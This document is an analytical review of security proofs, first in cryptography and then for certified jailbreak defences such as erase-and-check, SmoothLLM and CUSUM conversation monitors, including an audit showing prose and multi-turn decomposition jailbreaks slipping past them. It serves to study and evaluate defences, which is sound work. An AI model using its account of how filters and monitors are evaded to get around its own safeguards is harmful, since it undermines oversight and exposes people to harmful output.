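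Whether a small failure matters in cryptography therefore depends on how much margin the designers left and whether the attack is likely to improve. If a scheme with 128-bit security lost the same proportion of its exponent as 3SUM did, an attacker would still need about 2^127.95 operations. HAWK-512, however, lost 28% of its exponent. Other assumptions have failed completely. Koblitz and Menezes describe an encryption scheme whose designers claimed at least 80-bit security. Other researchers recovered its private keys in 5 minutes for one set of parameters and 30 minutes for another. An assumption can also fail after many years. In 2001 Schnorr identified a problem that must be hard for his blind signatures to be secure when a signer handles several sessions at once, and researchers found a fast solution for the relevant sizes only in 2021.

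### Random oracles and Fiat–Shamir

Many proofs also rely on an idealised model of a hash function, a function that turns any message into a string that looks random. In the random oracle model, the proof replaces the hash function with a black box that returns a fresh random answer to each new query and the same answer when a query is repeated.

The HAWK proof shows why this helps:

1. A real signer hashes the message, together with some random bits called a salt, to get a target h. The signer then uses the secret key to find a short vector w that matches h.
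2. The reduction has to supply the forger with convincing signatures but does not have the secret key. It therefore works backwards. It takes one of the random short vectors w that come with the one more shortest vector problem, calculates which target h it matches, and sets the black box's answer for that message and salt to h.
3. The forger is very unlikely to notice, because h looks random and the salt was hard to guess in advance.
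4. If the forger then produces a new signature, it almost always contains a new short vector, which solves the problem.

Nobody can carry out step 2 with a real hash function, because its published code determines every answer. The theorem therefore covers only attackers who treat the hash function as a black box, not those who exploit its code.

In 1998, Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi devised schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. Koblitz and Menezes replied that all such examples were contrived, and that more than two decades of study had produced no strong reason to distrust the random oracle model. They added that avoiding the model can make a scheme less secure. One variant of RSA signatures, designed to avoid random oracles, lets an attacker claim somebody else's signature, while ordinary RSA with a fixed exponent does not.

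This defence became harder to maintain in 2025, when Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov published *How to Prove False Statements*. They attacked a use of the Fiat–Shamir transform, which turns a conversation between a prover and a verifier into a single message from the prover. Suppose the prover wants to convince the verifier that a long computation produced a certain result. In the interactive version, the verifier sends random challenges, and a cheating prover will probably fail because it can't predict them. With Fiat–Shamir, the prover calculates each challenge by hashing the messages so far. If the hash function were a random oracle, the prover still couldn't predict the challenges.

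The researchers attacked a standard protocol based on a method called GKR, and developers use versions of it in practice. Its weakness is that the computation being proved can include the hash function. An attacker can design a computation that works out the coming challenge and uses it to make a false result pass. The researchers showed how to do this for any hash function, and how to rewrite any program so that its outputs stay the same but an attacker can "prove" that it gave any output at all. The random oracle proof could not cover this attack, because a random oracle has no code to put into a program.

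In the most practical versions, the attacker has to choose how the program is written, so a verifier who uses a program from a trusted source is much less exposed than one who accepts programs from strangers. Still, the example is far less contrived than those of 1998, and Koblitz and Menezes's assessment of the model now looks too favourable when applied to proofs about general computations.

### Errors in proofs

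Koblitz and Menezes list ten important security proofs that contained errors, seven of which had appeared at Crypto and Eurocrypt, two of the field's leading conferences. Some errors are easy to understand afterwards. In one RSA signature scheme, a valid signature s on a message M satisfies s³ = h(M) modulo a public number, where h is a hash function. To save time, a recipient can check many signatures at once by multiplying them and testing whether

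(s₁ · s₂ · … )³ = h(M₁) · h(M₂) · …

The proof assumed that all the messages were different, although the definition of security did not require this. An attacker can choose a message M′ that nobody signed, add three copies of it with the "signature" 1, and multiply one genuine signature by h(M′). Both sides of the equation gain a factor of h(M′)³, so the test still succeeds.

OAEP mixes a message with random bits before encrypting it with RSA or a similar function. Bellare and Rogaway published it in 1994 with a proof that people thought covered attackers who can request decryptions. In 2001 Shoup found a gap in the proof. The reduction uses the values the attacker has hashed to answer decryption requests without the secret key. Shoup showed that, with some encryption functions, an attacker could create a valid ciphertext without hashing the value the reduction needs. That year, Fujisaki,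 Okamoto, Pointcheval and Stern proved that OAEP is secure with RSA, because recovering a large enough part of RSA's input is about as hard as recovering all of it. Their reduction was looser than the original claim, but RSA users did not have to change anything.

OCB2, a method for encrypting and authenticating messages together, could not be rescued this way. It was published in 2004 with a security proof and became part of an international standard in 2009. In 2018 Inoue and Minematsu showed how to forge a message after obtaining the encryption of one other message, and later work showed how to recover plaintext. OCB2 uses a component that is secure only if the surrounding scheme follows certain restrictions. OCB2 violated these restrictions when it processed the last block of a message, and the proof did not account for this. A computer-checked proof would probably have exposed the error,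 because it would have had to show that OCB2 followed the restrictions.

When someone first finds a gap in a proof, it may not be clear whether the scheme will turn out like OAEP or like OCB2. Koblitz and Menezes recommend assuming the worst until someone shows otherwise. They blame the errors largely on how researchers publish. Authors and reviewers work to conference deadlines, and the proofs are often in appendices that reviewers don't have to read.

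### Loose reductions

A correct proof from a true assumption can still guarantee very little. Suppose that solving a problem takes 2¹²⁸ operations, and that a reduction turns any attack that takes T operations into a solution that takes 2⁶⁰ · T. Then

2⁶⁰ · T ≥ 2¹²⁸, so T ≥ 2⁶⁸.

The theorem guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2⁶⁸ operations. A group of computers performing 10¹⁵ operations per second could do that in about three and a half days, whereas 2¹²⁸ operations would take around 10¹⁶ years. To get a 128-bit guarantee from this reduction, the designers would need a problem that takes 2¹⁸⁸ operations to solve, which usually means larger keys and slower software.

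Such losses often arise because the reduction has to guess something. If an attacker hashes 2⁶⁰ values and the reduction must guess which one the forgery will use, it guesses correctly with probability 2⁻⁶⁰. A reduction for a single user can also lose security when it is extended to many users, because it may have to guess which user the attacker will target. With about a billion users, the loss is about 30 bits.

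A reduction can be loose even if no faster attack exists. The best known attack may still take 2¹²⁸ operations, and a better proof might remove the loss. But if developers choose key sizes as if the reduction lost nothing, their confidence in the last 60 bits comes from the failure of known attacks, not from the theorem. *Another Look at Provable Security* (Menezes, 2012) makes a similar point about the continuing importance of "old-fashioned cryptanalysis" and sound engineering.

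### The dispute over provable security

*Another Look at "Provable Security"* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2004) argued that the theorem-proof approach of pure mathematics is "of limited relevance" to cryptography and often leads to misleading papers. The 2007 journal version softened this to "often of limited relevance". Koblitz and Menezes would prefer to call a security proof an "argument". Most people expect a proof to be certain and too technical for them to question, whereas an educated outsider can examine and doubt an argument. They worry that the word "proof" discourages further study of a scheme, and that practitioners may not realise how idealised a proof's assumptions are.

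Goldreich, a theoretical computer scientist, replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that it felt ridiculous to have to answer such a claim, and he accused Koblitz and Menezes of philosophical flaws and misconceptions about theoretical research. Yet he is stricter than they are about random oracles, and thinks proofs that rely on them are not rigorous enough. In his conclusions to the work with Canetti and Halevi, he accepted a random oracle proof as a sanity check but not as evidence that a real scheme is secure.

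Katz, another defender, called it "snobbery at its purest" to reject cryptographic proofs for falling short of pure mathematics. Koblitz and Menezes quote this with approval. In their textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, Katz and Lindell say that rigorous proofs helped turn cryptography from an art into a science. But they also warn students that a scheme with a proof may be insecure in practice, and that an attacker should look for weaknesses in the assumptions or differences between the definition and the real world. Damgård's reply, *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography* (2007), likewise says that theorists and practitioners both often misunderstand what a proof means in practice.

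Despite the tone of the debate, both sides accept that a proof is conditional, that it makes designers state their goals precisely, and that it rules out some attacks so that testers can concentrate on others. Koblitz and Menezes add that difficulty in finding a proof can reveal a real weakness. The two sides disagree mainly about how much weight a proof deserves and whether a scheme without one is acceptable. Koblitz and Menezes object that designers sometimes complicate a scheme just to make a proof work, which can create new weaknesses.

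HAWK gives some support to both sides. Its theorem played no part in choosing the key sizes, as Koblitz and Menezes might have expected. But the part that failed in July 2026 was the estimate based on years of ordinary cryptanalysis, which they recommend relying on.

### How far the comparison with language models goes

A proof about a language model's safeguard can fail in any of these ways. The comparison with cryptography is less helpful in other respects, mostly because cryptographers have advantages that safeguard developers lack.

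Cryptographers can define their goals exactly. For example, a forged HAWK signature is one that passes verification although the signer never produced it, and anyone with the public key and the signer's records can check this. But "harmful" has no agreed formal definition, so a proof about whether a model's outputs are harmful has to use a substitute definition, which can be wrong even if every other premise is true.

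Cryptographic assumptions also receive organised public scrutiny. NIST encouraged people to attack the candidate schemes and look for errors in their proofs in a forum message, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* (Liu, 2025). HAWK's designers published a full specification and a weakened version to attack, and the scheme failed before anyone depended on it. Assumptions about language models are often specific to one method or one model, and developers may replace the model before many people have studied those assumptions.

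This advantage is smaller than it used to be. HAWK had survived two years of expert review when an AI model broke its security estimate in 60 hours, largely by combining existing tools. Years without a successful attack are evidence only to the extent that people tried to find one, and AI can now add a great deal of effort in a week. The age of an assumption is therefore a less reliable guide than it was, though older and more heavily studied assumptions are probably safer from this than newer ones like HAWK's.

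Finally, cryptographers can often compensate for a better attack by using larger keys. Doubling the size of HAWK's keys would have restored its strength, though it would have made the scheme slower and larger by a known amount. Developers of language model safeguards have no setting that makes every attack harder by a predictable amount.

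## What do certificates against jailbreaks prove?

Some jailbreak defences have a setting with a predictable effect, but only against one kind of attack. In 2023 researchers published GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a program that searches for a suffix that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The suffix usually looks like gibberish. Two defences from later that year, erase-and-check and SmoothLLM, came with theorems about such suffixes.

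### Erase-and-check

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the version of erase-and-check for suffixes, which Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, describe along with more general ones, the developer picks a number d and a filter that labels any text as harmful or harmless. The procedure then has three steps:

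1. Run the filter on the prompt as received.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on what remains, then do the same with the last two tokens deleted, and so on up to d.
3. Flag the prompt if the filter flagged any of these d + 1 versions.

The proof is short. Let P be a harmful request and x a suffix of at most d tokens. When the procedure has deleted exactly as many tokens as x contains, P is left. If the filter flags P, the procedure therefore flags P + x. If the filter's answers are partly random, the procedure is at least as likely to flag P + x as the filter is to flag P. Averaging over a collection D of harmful requests gives the theorem:

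average over D of Pr[procedure flags P + x] ≥ average over D of Pr[filter flags P], for every x of at most d tokens.

The argument holds whatever x contains. Llama 2, one of the models Kumar and colleagues used as a filter, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. There are therefore about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and 21 checks cover all of them.

This is a real gain. Kumar and colleagues also trained a small classifier, DistilBERT, as a filter, and it caught every bare request in their test. When they adapted GCG to attack the filter without erase-and-check, 20-token suffixes reduced its detection rate to zero. With erase-and-check, the filter provably catches every one of those requests again.

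However, the guarantee is only as strong as the filter's ability to detect harmful requests. Llama 2 caught 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, and DistilBERT caught all 120 that Kumar and colleagues had held out from its training. These are the certified detection rates, which can be computed without running an attack. Even for similar requests, catching 120 out of 120 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.5%, at 95% confidence. The figures give no assurance for other kinds of requests. AdvBench requests are blunt and average about 16 tokens, and DistilBERT had been trained on 400 other AdvBench requests.

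An attacker chooses the request as well as the suffix. The theorem applies to a request with a suffix only if the filter catches the same wording without one. An attacker who rephrases a request until the filter passes it doesn't need a suffix.

### The cost to harmless users

A filter that flagged everything would earn a certified detection rate of 100%, so the certificate means little without the rate of false alarms. Erase-and-check raises that rate because a single mistake among d + 1 checks is enough to flag a harmless prompt. If each check errs independently 1% of the time and d is 20, the share of harmless prompts flagged is

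1 − 0.99²¹ ≈ 19%.

Kumar and colleagues measured much less than this. With d at 20, Llama 2 flagged about 3% of harmless prompts and DistilBERT about 2%. Errors on nearly identical texts are not independent, and DistilBERT's training data included shortened versions of harmless prompts. But the test prompts, written by ChatGPT, averaged only about 15 tokens, so 20 deletions would erase a typical one entirely. Longer prompts seem to fare worse. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, tested several defences on a benchmark of harmless instructions. Erase-and-check cut the share that GPT-3.5 followed correctly from 63.2% to 47.2%, and the share that Vicuna, an open model, followed correctly from 38.1% to 19.3%.

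The theorem extends to extra tokens placed elsewhere in the prompt, but checking for them takes more computation. The procedure has to try deleting every subset of tokens up to a maximum size if the extra tokens could be scattered anywhere, and a 30-token prompt has 593,775 subsets of exactly six tokens. Checking one harmless prompt with DistilBERT took 0.32 seconds with up to two deletions and 28 seconds with up to six. Kumar and colleagues therefore also offer faster versions without a certificate. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts and still caught over 90% of GCG attacks.

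Certificates against jailbreaks prove only that an attacker can't make a harmful prompt look harmless. They don't cover attempts to make a harmless prompt look harmful, on the assumption that users have no reason to do this to their own prompts. That assumption is reasonable for jailbreaks, but in a prompt injection someone else writes part of what the model reads, and that person might want the user's request blocked.

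### SmoothLLM

The SmoothLLM defence relies on jailbreak suffixes being fragile. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that GCG's suffixes worked on 98% of AdvBench requests with Vicuna and about half with Llama 2, but that replacing a random 10% of a suffix's characters brought success below 1%. Their defence makes N copies of the incoming prompt, replaces a random share q of the characters in each, and sends all the copies to the model. A judge program decides which replies are jailbroken. If more than half are jailbroken, SmoothLLM returns one of them. Otherwise it returns one of the others, so a tie counts as a successful defence.

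Let α be the probability that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The copies are independent, so the defence succeeds with probability

DSP = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. For ten copies this gives:

| Chance that one copy defeats the attack (α) | Defence succeeds, tie counted as success | Defence succeeds, tie counted as failure |
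|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.01% |

Adding copies to the vote moves the defence's success rate towards 100% when α, the chance that one altered copy stops the attack, is well above one half, but towards zero when α is below one half. At α = 0.1, one altered copy would stop the attack 10% of the time, while a vote over ten copies would stop it 0.2% of the time.

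The theorem needs a value for α, and this is where the fragility of suffixes enters as a premise. Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters have changed, and succeeds otherwise. The rest is counting. Suppose that the prompt has m characters, that s of them belong to the suffix, and that SmoothLLM picks M positions in each copy. The probability that exactly i of those positions fall in the suffix is

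Pr[X = i] = C(s, i) · C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M),

and α is the probability that at least k of them do, less a small correction because a replacement character sometimes equals the original.

The GCG prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. At q = 10%, SmoothLLM picks 16 positions, of which about nine fall in the suffix on average. Ten copies almost always stop the attack if k is 5, where α is about 0.99, but almost never do if k is 12, where α is just under 0.10. With the same software, settings and prompt length, the guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on k, a property of the attacker's suffix.

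Robey and colleagues print C(M, i) in the formula where C(s, i) belongs. In the example, the printed formula would put α below 0.00002 even for k = 5, which contradicts their plots, so the error is probably only in the write-up. As with the gap in OAEP's proof, correcting it doesn't change the scheme. The proof also assumes that altering the request itself makes no difference. The definition of k-instability covers changes only to the suffix, but SmoothLLM alters characters throughout the prompt.

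A certificate also depends on the judge that decides whether a reply is jailbroken. For GCG attacks, Robey and colleagues counted a reply as jailbroken unless it contained a phrase from a list, such as "I'm sorry". A reply that apologised and then complied would therefore count as a successful defence. When prompts were heavily altered, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and the judge wrongly counted that as a jailbreak.

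### How much a vote can establish

A developer could try to avoid using k by inferring α from the votes on the incoming prompt. Randomized smoothing, the method for images that inspired SmoothLLM, produces its certificates this way, but it takes hundreds or thousands of samples per image, while SmoothLLM typically uses no more than 20 per prompt.

With very few copies, even a unanimous vote is weak evidence. If α is one half, each copy's vote is a coin toss, and five copies all agree, one way or the other, with probability 2/32, or 6.25%. That is above the 5% threshold for ruling out chance. For six copies, the probability is 2/64, or about 3.1%, which is why Pratap and colleagues give six as the minimum for a certificate based on votes. Their minimum assumes a two-sided test. If the developer only tests whether α is above one half, five copies are enough, because the probability that all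 five refuse by chance is 1/32.

With ten copies, the two-sided test requires at least nine to agree. SmoothLLM will act on a six-to-four vote, but such a vote certifies nothing. Even ten refusals out of ten show only that α is above about 0.69.

### Allowing some altered copies to succeed

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really stop working once k characters have changed. On Llama 2 and Vicuna they found no such threshold. Success fell off roughly exponentially and then levelled out above zero. For GCG against Llama 2, with randomly replaced characters, they fitted

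success rate after i changes ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376·i) + 0.013.

They therefore call a suffix (k, ε)-unstable if altered copies with at least k changes in the suffix still succeed with probability at most ε. Setting ε to zero removes the sharpest part of the old premise's unreality only on paper, since it simply brings back the claim that such copies never succeed. For other values the bound becomes

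α ≥ (1 − ε) · Pr[X ≥ k].

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organisation wants the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time and accepts ε = 0.05. The fitted curve drops below 5% at 5.49 changes, so k is 6. With a 240-character prompt, a 100-character suffix and q = 10%, Pr[X ≥ 6] is about 0.978 and α is at least 0.93. They suggest ten copies, but by the formula two are enough. A tie counts as success, so the defence fails only if both copies fail, which happens at most 0.5% of the time.

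That ease is suspicious because ε is defined for one suffix and the random changes made to it, while its value comes from a curve averaged over many suffixes. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix survives the changes 5% of the time, in which case ten copies stop practically every attack. It could also mean that one suffix in twenty always survives and the others never do. Adding more copies would then never stop the suffixes that survive, and an attacker who finds one can keep using it.

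The new premise is still more realistic than k-instability, and it shows a limit that k-instability did not. The fitted curve never falls below 1.3%, so no choice of k supports an ε of 1% for this attack. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also found a higher floor for PAIR, an attack in which one language model rewrites a request until another accepts it. The floor is higher because changing a few letters leaves the meaning of a fluent prompt intact. They note that the fitted numbers may not carry over to other models or attacks, and that they tested only models with 7 billion parameters. Their threat model excludes attackers who adapt to the altered copies within a single run. Robey and colleagues had tried an adaptive version of GCG, which did no better than the ordinary one, but that result covers only one attack.

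### Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing

Lin and colleagues drop k from their main theorem. Their defence first damages each copy, by changing characters or words, and then repairs it with an operation such as spell-checking, paraphrasing or summarising before the model answers. The vote works as in SmoothLLM. The theorem says that the defence succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if

α ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) ).

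For ten copies and δ = 0.05, the theorem's condition is that α is at least 0.89. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight and the condition required, but their proof shows only that the condition is sufficient. By the exact formula, an α of about 0.70 is enough. With fewer than six copies, the condition cannot be met because α would have to exceed 1. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the two-copy version that they also test, although that version stopped at least 99% of GCG attacks on Llama 2.

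The theorem holds for any defence that takes a majority vote of independent trials, but it does not show that α is high enough. To connect α with the amount of damage q, Lin and colleagues assume that α(q) ≥ L · q for some constant L, which they call a Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant sets a maximum rate of change, but they need a minimum rate at which refusals rise as the damage increases, and the proof does not establish one. An attack that works through the meaning of a prompt may hardly weaken when a paraphrase preserves that meaning.

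The paper's experiments show the premise failing. In its best configuration, the defence reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 95.2% to zero, while Vicuna still followed 36.7% of harmless instructions correctly, close to the 38.1% it followed without a defence. With SmoothLLM, it followed only 19.8%. But PAIR still succeeded 20% of the time, and AutoDAN-Turbo, a program that combines jailbreak strategies, succeeded 38% of the time. If every prompt had met the condition for δ = 0.05, the theorem would have limited the expected success rate to 5%, so probably at least a third of AutoDAN-Turbo's prompts did not meet it. The defence is a clear practical improvement, but the word "guaranteed" in the paper's title applies only when α is known to be high.

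### Which premises can a developer check in advance?

A certificate can be proved without assuming fragility. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) classifies many random selections of a prompt's tokens, takes a vote, and certifies how many token edits the verdict can withstand. If a prompt has 100 tokens and each selection keeps ten, about 58% of selections avoid any given five tokens. Editing those five can change at most 42% of the votes, so a verdict with more than about 92% of the votes will survive the edit, whatever the attacker writes. If each selection keeps 50 tokens, only 3% avoid the edited ones, and no verdict can be certified against five edits. The classifier therefore has to work from small fragments, and the procedure can abstain when the vote is too close. As with certificates for images, a certified verdict may still be wrong.

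| Defence | What the developer can measure beforehand | What depends on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | How often the filter catches sample requests | The added text has at most d tokens, and the filter would catch the request without it |
| SmoothLLM | The judge's accuracy on sample replies | The suffix stops working after k changes |
| (k, ε)-unstable version | Average survival of known suffixes | This suffix survives k or more changes with probability at most ε |
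| Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing | Refusal rates on known attacks | The model refuses enough altered copies of this prompt |
| Random selection of tokens | Accuracy on fragments of sample prompts | The attacker edits no more tokens than the certificate covers |

The premises in the last column differ in how much they assume about the attacker. Those for erase-and-check and random token selection limit only how much text the attacker adds or edits. Anyone can state in advance which attacks fall outside that limit, and a developer can extend it by running more checks or accepting more errors. The smoothing theorems assume that the attack has a particular flaw, which the developer can test for only in attacks that already exist.

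After a prompt arrives, a developer can estimate α directly by sending the model a few hundred altered copies of it. The developer no longer needs k or ε, but the guarantee becomes a measurement of that one prompt, and the measurement relies on the judge to detect harmful replies.

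## Do the premises of jailbreak certificates hold for attacks in circulation?

Researchers designed erase-and-check and SmoothLLM to stop suffixes optimised by a program, but many of the jailbreaks shared online are ordinary prose. In August 2026 Pratap and colleagues published an audit of six defences against prompts of this kind. They identified the premise each defence depends on, predicted what the results would look like if that premise were false, and compared the predictions with 13,800 test records. Most of the predictions were correct. The audit gives good evidence that the premises do not hold for these attacks, but weaker evidence about whether the defences help or harm.

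### Attacks with no suffix to erase

Pratap and colleagues call a jailbreak semantic if it reads like normal text and contains no short passage whose removal would make it fail. The attacker might present the request as a scene in a story, invent a character who answers every question, or spread the goal over several innocent-looking messages. The harmful request is then part of the meaning of the whole text, so deleting the last paragraph of such a story usually leaves the request intact. A model can also understand misspelled words, so changing a tenth of the characters may not obscure the request either.

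The erase-and-check theorem still holds for these prompts, since it also covers a suffix of length zero. But in that case it guarantees only that the procedure catches a prompt at least as often as its filter does. The published figures for the filters come from very different prompts. Llama 2's 92% detection rate is for requests of 8 to 33 tokens, while the audit's prompts averaged about 400. Kumar and colleagues also instructed Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" whenever a request was unclear, and a long piece of fiction may well be unclear.

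SmoothLLM's theorem gives no guarantee if the defence changes fewer characters than are needed to stop the attack, though the model may still refuse every altered copy of the prompt.

### How the audit worked

Pratap and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They ran the models on their own workstation with Ollama, a program for using such models without a provider's moderation. They assembled 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, along with some they wrote themselves. They used the same prompts whichever defence was in place. The classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled each reply as a jailbreak or not, and three people checked some of the labels.

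Theorems support three of the defences (SmoothLLM, erase-and-check and the sequential monitor), though the monitor's theorem applies to a rule that the auditors added. The other three have only experimental support.

| Defence | What it does | Premise | Prediction if the premise is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Takes a vote over ten copies with altered characters | Changing characters breaks the attack | Attacks succeed at least as often as without it |
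| Erase-and-check | Filters shortened versions of the prompt | Deleting the end leaves a plainly harmful request | Deleting more makes no difference |
| Sequential monitor | Checks the conversation after every turn | Suspicion rises during an attack | Alarms are rare or late, or no better than chance |
| Semantic smoothing | Takes a vote over reworded copies | Rewording breaks the attack | Attacks succeed at least as often as without it |
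| Self-denoised smoothing | Hides some words, has the model fill them in, then takes a vote | Filling in the gaps removes the attack | Results follow the model's own tendency to refuse |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks text that is statistically unusual | Attacks are statistically unusual | Almost no detections |

Many of the 13,800 records are not independent of each other. Only 600 come from models tested without a defence. Another 4,800 reuse the same 100 prompts at different settings of erase-and-check and the perplexity filter, and 6,000 come from the sequential monitor.

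### Results for single prompts

The table gives the attack success rate in per cent for the five defences that the auditors tested on single prompts.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-denoised smoothing | Semantic smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
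| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 10.66 | 16.00 | 11.53 |

No defence lowered the mean attack success rate by more than 2.67 percentage points. With erase-and-check, the rate was 13.16% whether the procedure deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, as Pratap and colleagues had predicted. The perplexity test detected no attacks in 3,000 records, consistent with its designers' warning that it fails on prompts written by people. In 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, attacks succeeded more often with the defence than without it.

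That last figure is less bad than it sounds, because four of the six models refused all 100 prompts when undefended, so 20 of the 30 combinations could only stay at zero or get worse. Six of the other ten improved. The largest change in the table is an improvement, from 56% to 28% for Granite with self-denoised smoothing.

Five of the 11 increases also involve erase-and-check or the perplexity filter. As published, these defences can only block a prompt, so they cannot turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Random variation in the replies is unlikely to explain DeepSeek's rise from 0 to 11 successes in 100, so the audit's version of erase-and-check probably differs from the published one. Pratap and colleagues also count 91 successful jailbreaks among records in which every shortened version of the prompt was unsafe. This too suggests a difference, because the published procedure blocks a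 prompt as soon as the filter flags one version. The probable difference makes the identical results at all three depths harder to interpret. The mean is also close to the undefended mean only because 17 fewer successes on Phi-4 and Granite nearly cancel 16 new ones on the other models.

SmoothLLM alters prompts, so it could make a model less safe. Pratap and colleagues suggest that scrambling characters leaves the meaning of the attack intact but interferes with the patterns that lead a model to refuse, especially if the model is already close to complying. If so, scrambling more characters should make Phi-4 even less safe, but they did not test this. Phi-4's rise from 24% to 38% has a p-value of about 0.03, with no correction for the 30 comparisons in the table. Across all six models, attacks succeeded 91 times with SmoothLLM and 80 times without it, a difference that chance could easily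 produce.

### How reliable are the success rates?

The undefended figures come from a single reply to each prompt, although the models choose their words partly at random. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) report in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that Llama 2 gave no harmful answers to 50 harmful requests when it replied once to each. When it replied 100 times to each at Ollama's default setting, a language model acting as judge found a jailbreak for half of the requests. The four zeros in the audit's baseline therefore do not mean that those models would always refuse.

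An attack's measured success rate also depends on the judge. When Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, changed only the model that judged the replies, the reported success rate of one suffix attack ranged from 6% to 88%. Pratap and colleagues used the same judge for every defence, so their comparisons between defences are more reliable than their absolute figures. But the judge could still make different mistakes on different defences, for example if scrambled prompts lead to confused replies, as they did in SmoothLLM's original tests. The auditors do not report how many labels people checked or how often those people agreed with the classifier.

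*SoK* (2025), a comparison of jailbreak guardrails by another team, reports similar results for SmoothLLM on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using a different judge. SmoothLLM cut the success rate of GCG, the suffix attack it was designed to stop, from 13% to 2%. But the success rate of 1,000 jailbreak prompts circulated online rose from 7.8% to 11.5%. This increase is smaller than the one for Phi-4, but it rests on ten times as many prompts, so it is better evidence that SmoothLLM can do some harm. Averaged over nine attacks, success rose from 23.7% to 30.3%, but one multi-turn attack accounts for all of that rise.

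On the evidence of the two studies, SmoothLLM still works against fragile suffixes and its theorem is still correct, but neither fact is much reason to trust it against the prose jailbreaks that people actually share. The audit provides little evidence about erase-and-check as published. The main reason to doubt it is that its certificate depends on a filter that may not recognise prose jailbreaks.

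Pratap and colleagues also conclude that choosing a model matters more than choosing a defence. Granite and Phi-4 account for most of the successful single-prompt attacks under every defence, but the prompts were public, so developers of the other four models may have trained them to refuse these prompts.

### Sequential monitors and CUSUM

In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. A sequential monitor is a guardrail that rereads the conversation after every turn and decides whether to stop it. The designers of the monitor in the audit had reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark, but they had not specified a rule for combining evidence across turns, so Pratap and colleagues chose CUSUM (cumulative sum). The statistician E. S. Page introduced this method in 1954, and factories use it to detect when a production process has gone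 wrong.

The rule needs a number ℓ for each turn. This is the logarithm of a ratio, namely how often the turn's suspicion score occurs in attacks divided by how often it occurs in harmless conversations. If the score is twice as common in attacks, ℓ is ln 2, or about 0.69. If it is half as common, ℓ is −0.69. The monitor keeps a running total G, which starts at zero and never falls below it:

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ).

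It raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold h. Because G cannot fall below zero, an attacker cannot use a long harmless introduction to offset later harmful text.

Suppose h is 2. If every turn's score in an attack is twice as common in attacks as in harmless conversations, the total rises to 0.69, 1.39 and then 2.08, and the alarm sounds on the third turn. If suspicious turns alternate with reassuring ones, the total moves between 0 and 0.69 and the alarm never sounds. If attacks and harmless conversations produce each score equally often, every ℓ is zero and the total doesn't change.

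*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that, for a given limit on false alarms, there are lower bounds on how long any detector must take to notice a change, and that CUSUM reaches them asymptotically, as the limit becomes very strict. This optimality theorem assumes that ℓ is negative on average before the attack begins and positive on average afterward. *SafeDream* (2026), which describes another CUSUM monitor for jailbreaks, makes much the same assumption, that risk scores during an attack stay above the average for harmless conversations.

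Even an optimal rule can be too slow. In theory, the delay is roughly ln(γ) divided by the average ℓ during an attack, where γ is the average number of turns between false alarms. If a developer accepts one false alarm per 1,000 turns and the average ℓ is 0.69, the delay is about 6.9 / 0.69, or ten turns, but the audit's conversations had only four. The usual form of the theorem also assumes independent scores, but a monitor that rereads the whole conversation counts the early messages again at every turn. The theorem would therefore have been a poor guide to this test even if suspicion had risen.

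### What the monitor caught

Attacks succeeded in 2,526 of the 6,000 monitored conversations (42.1%). The monitor raised an alarm in 306 of these (12.11%). It also flagged 523 of the other 3,474 conversations (15.1%), so an alarm was slightly more likely when the attack failed. Against DeepSeek, 75.7% of attacks succeeded, but the monitor raised alarms in only 12.7% of conversations. For Gemma, the figures were 21.0% and 26.8%. Pratap and colleagues conclude that suspicion did not build up as CUSUM requires, and the results fit that explanation.

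The auditors call the 3,474 conversations "clean", but these were failed attacks rather than chats with ordinary users, so 15.1% is not a false-alarm rate in the usual sense. It might be reasonable for a monitor to flag an attempted attack even if the model then refuses. The auditors also do not say whether an alarm ended the conversation. If it did, some of the 523 alarms may have stopped attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

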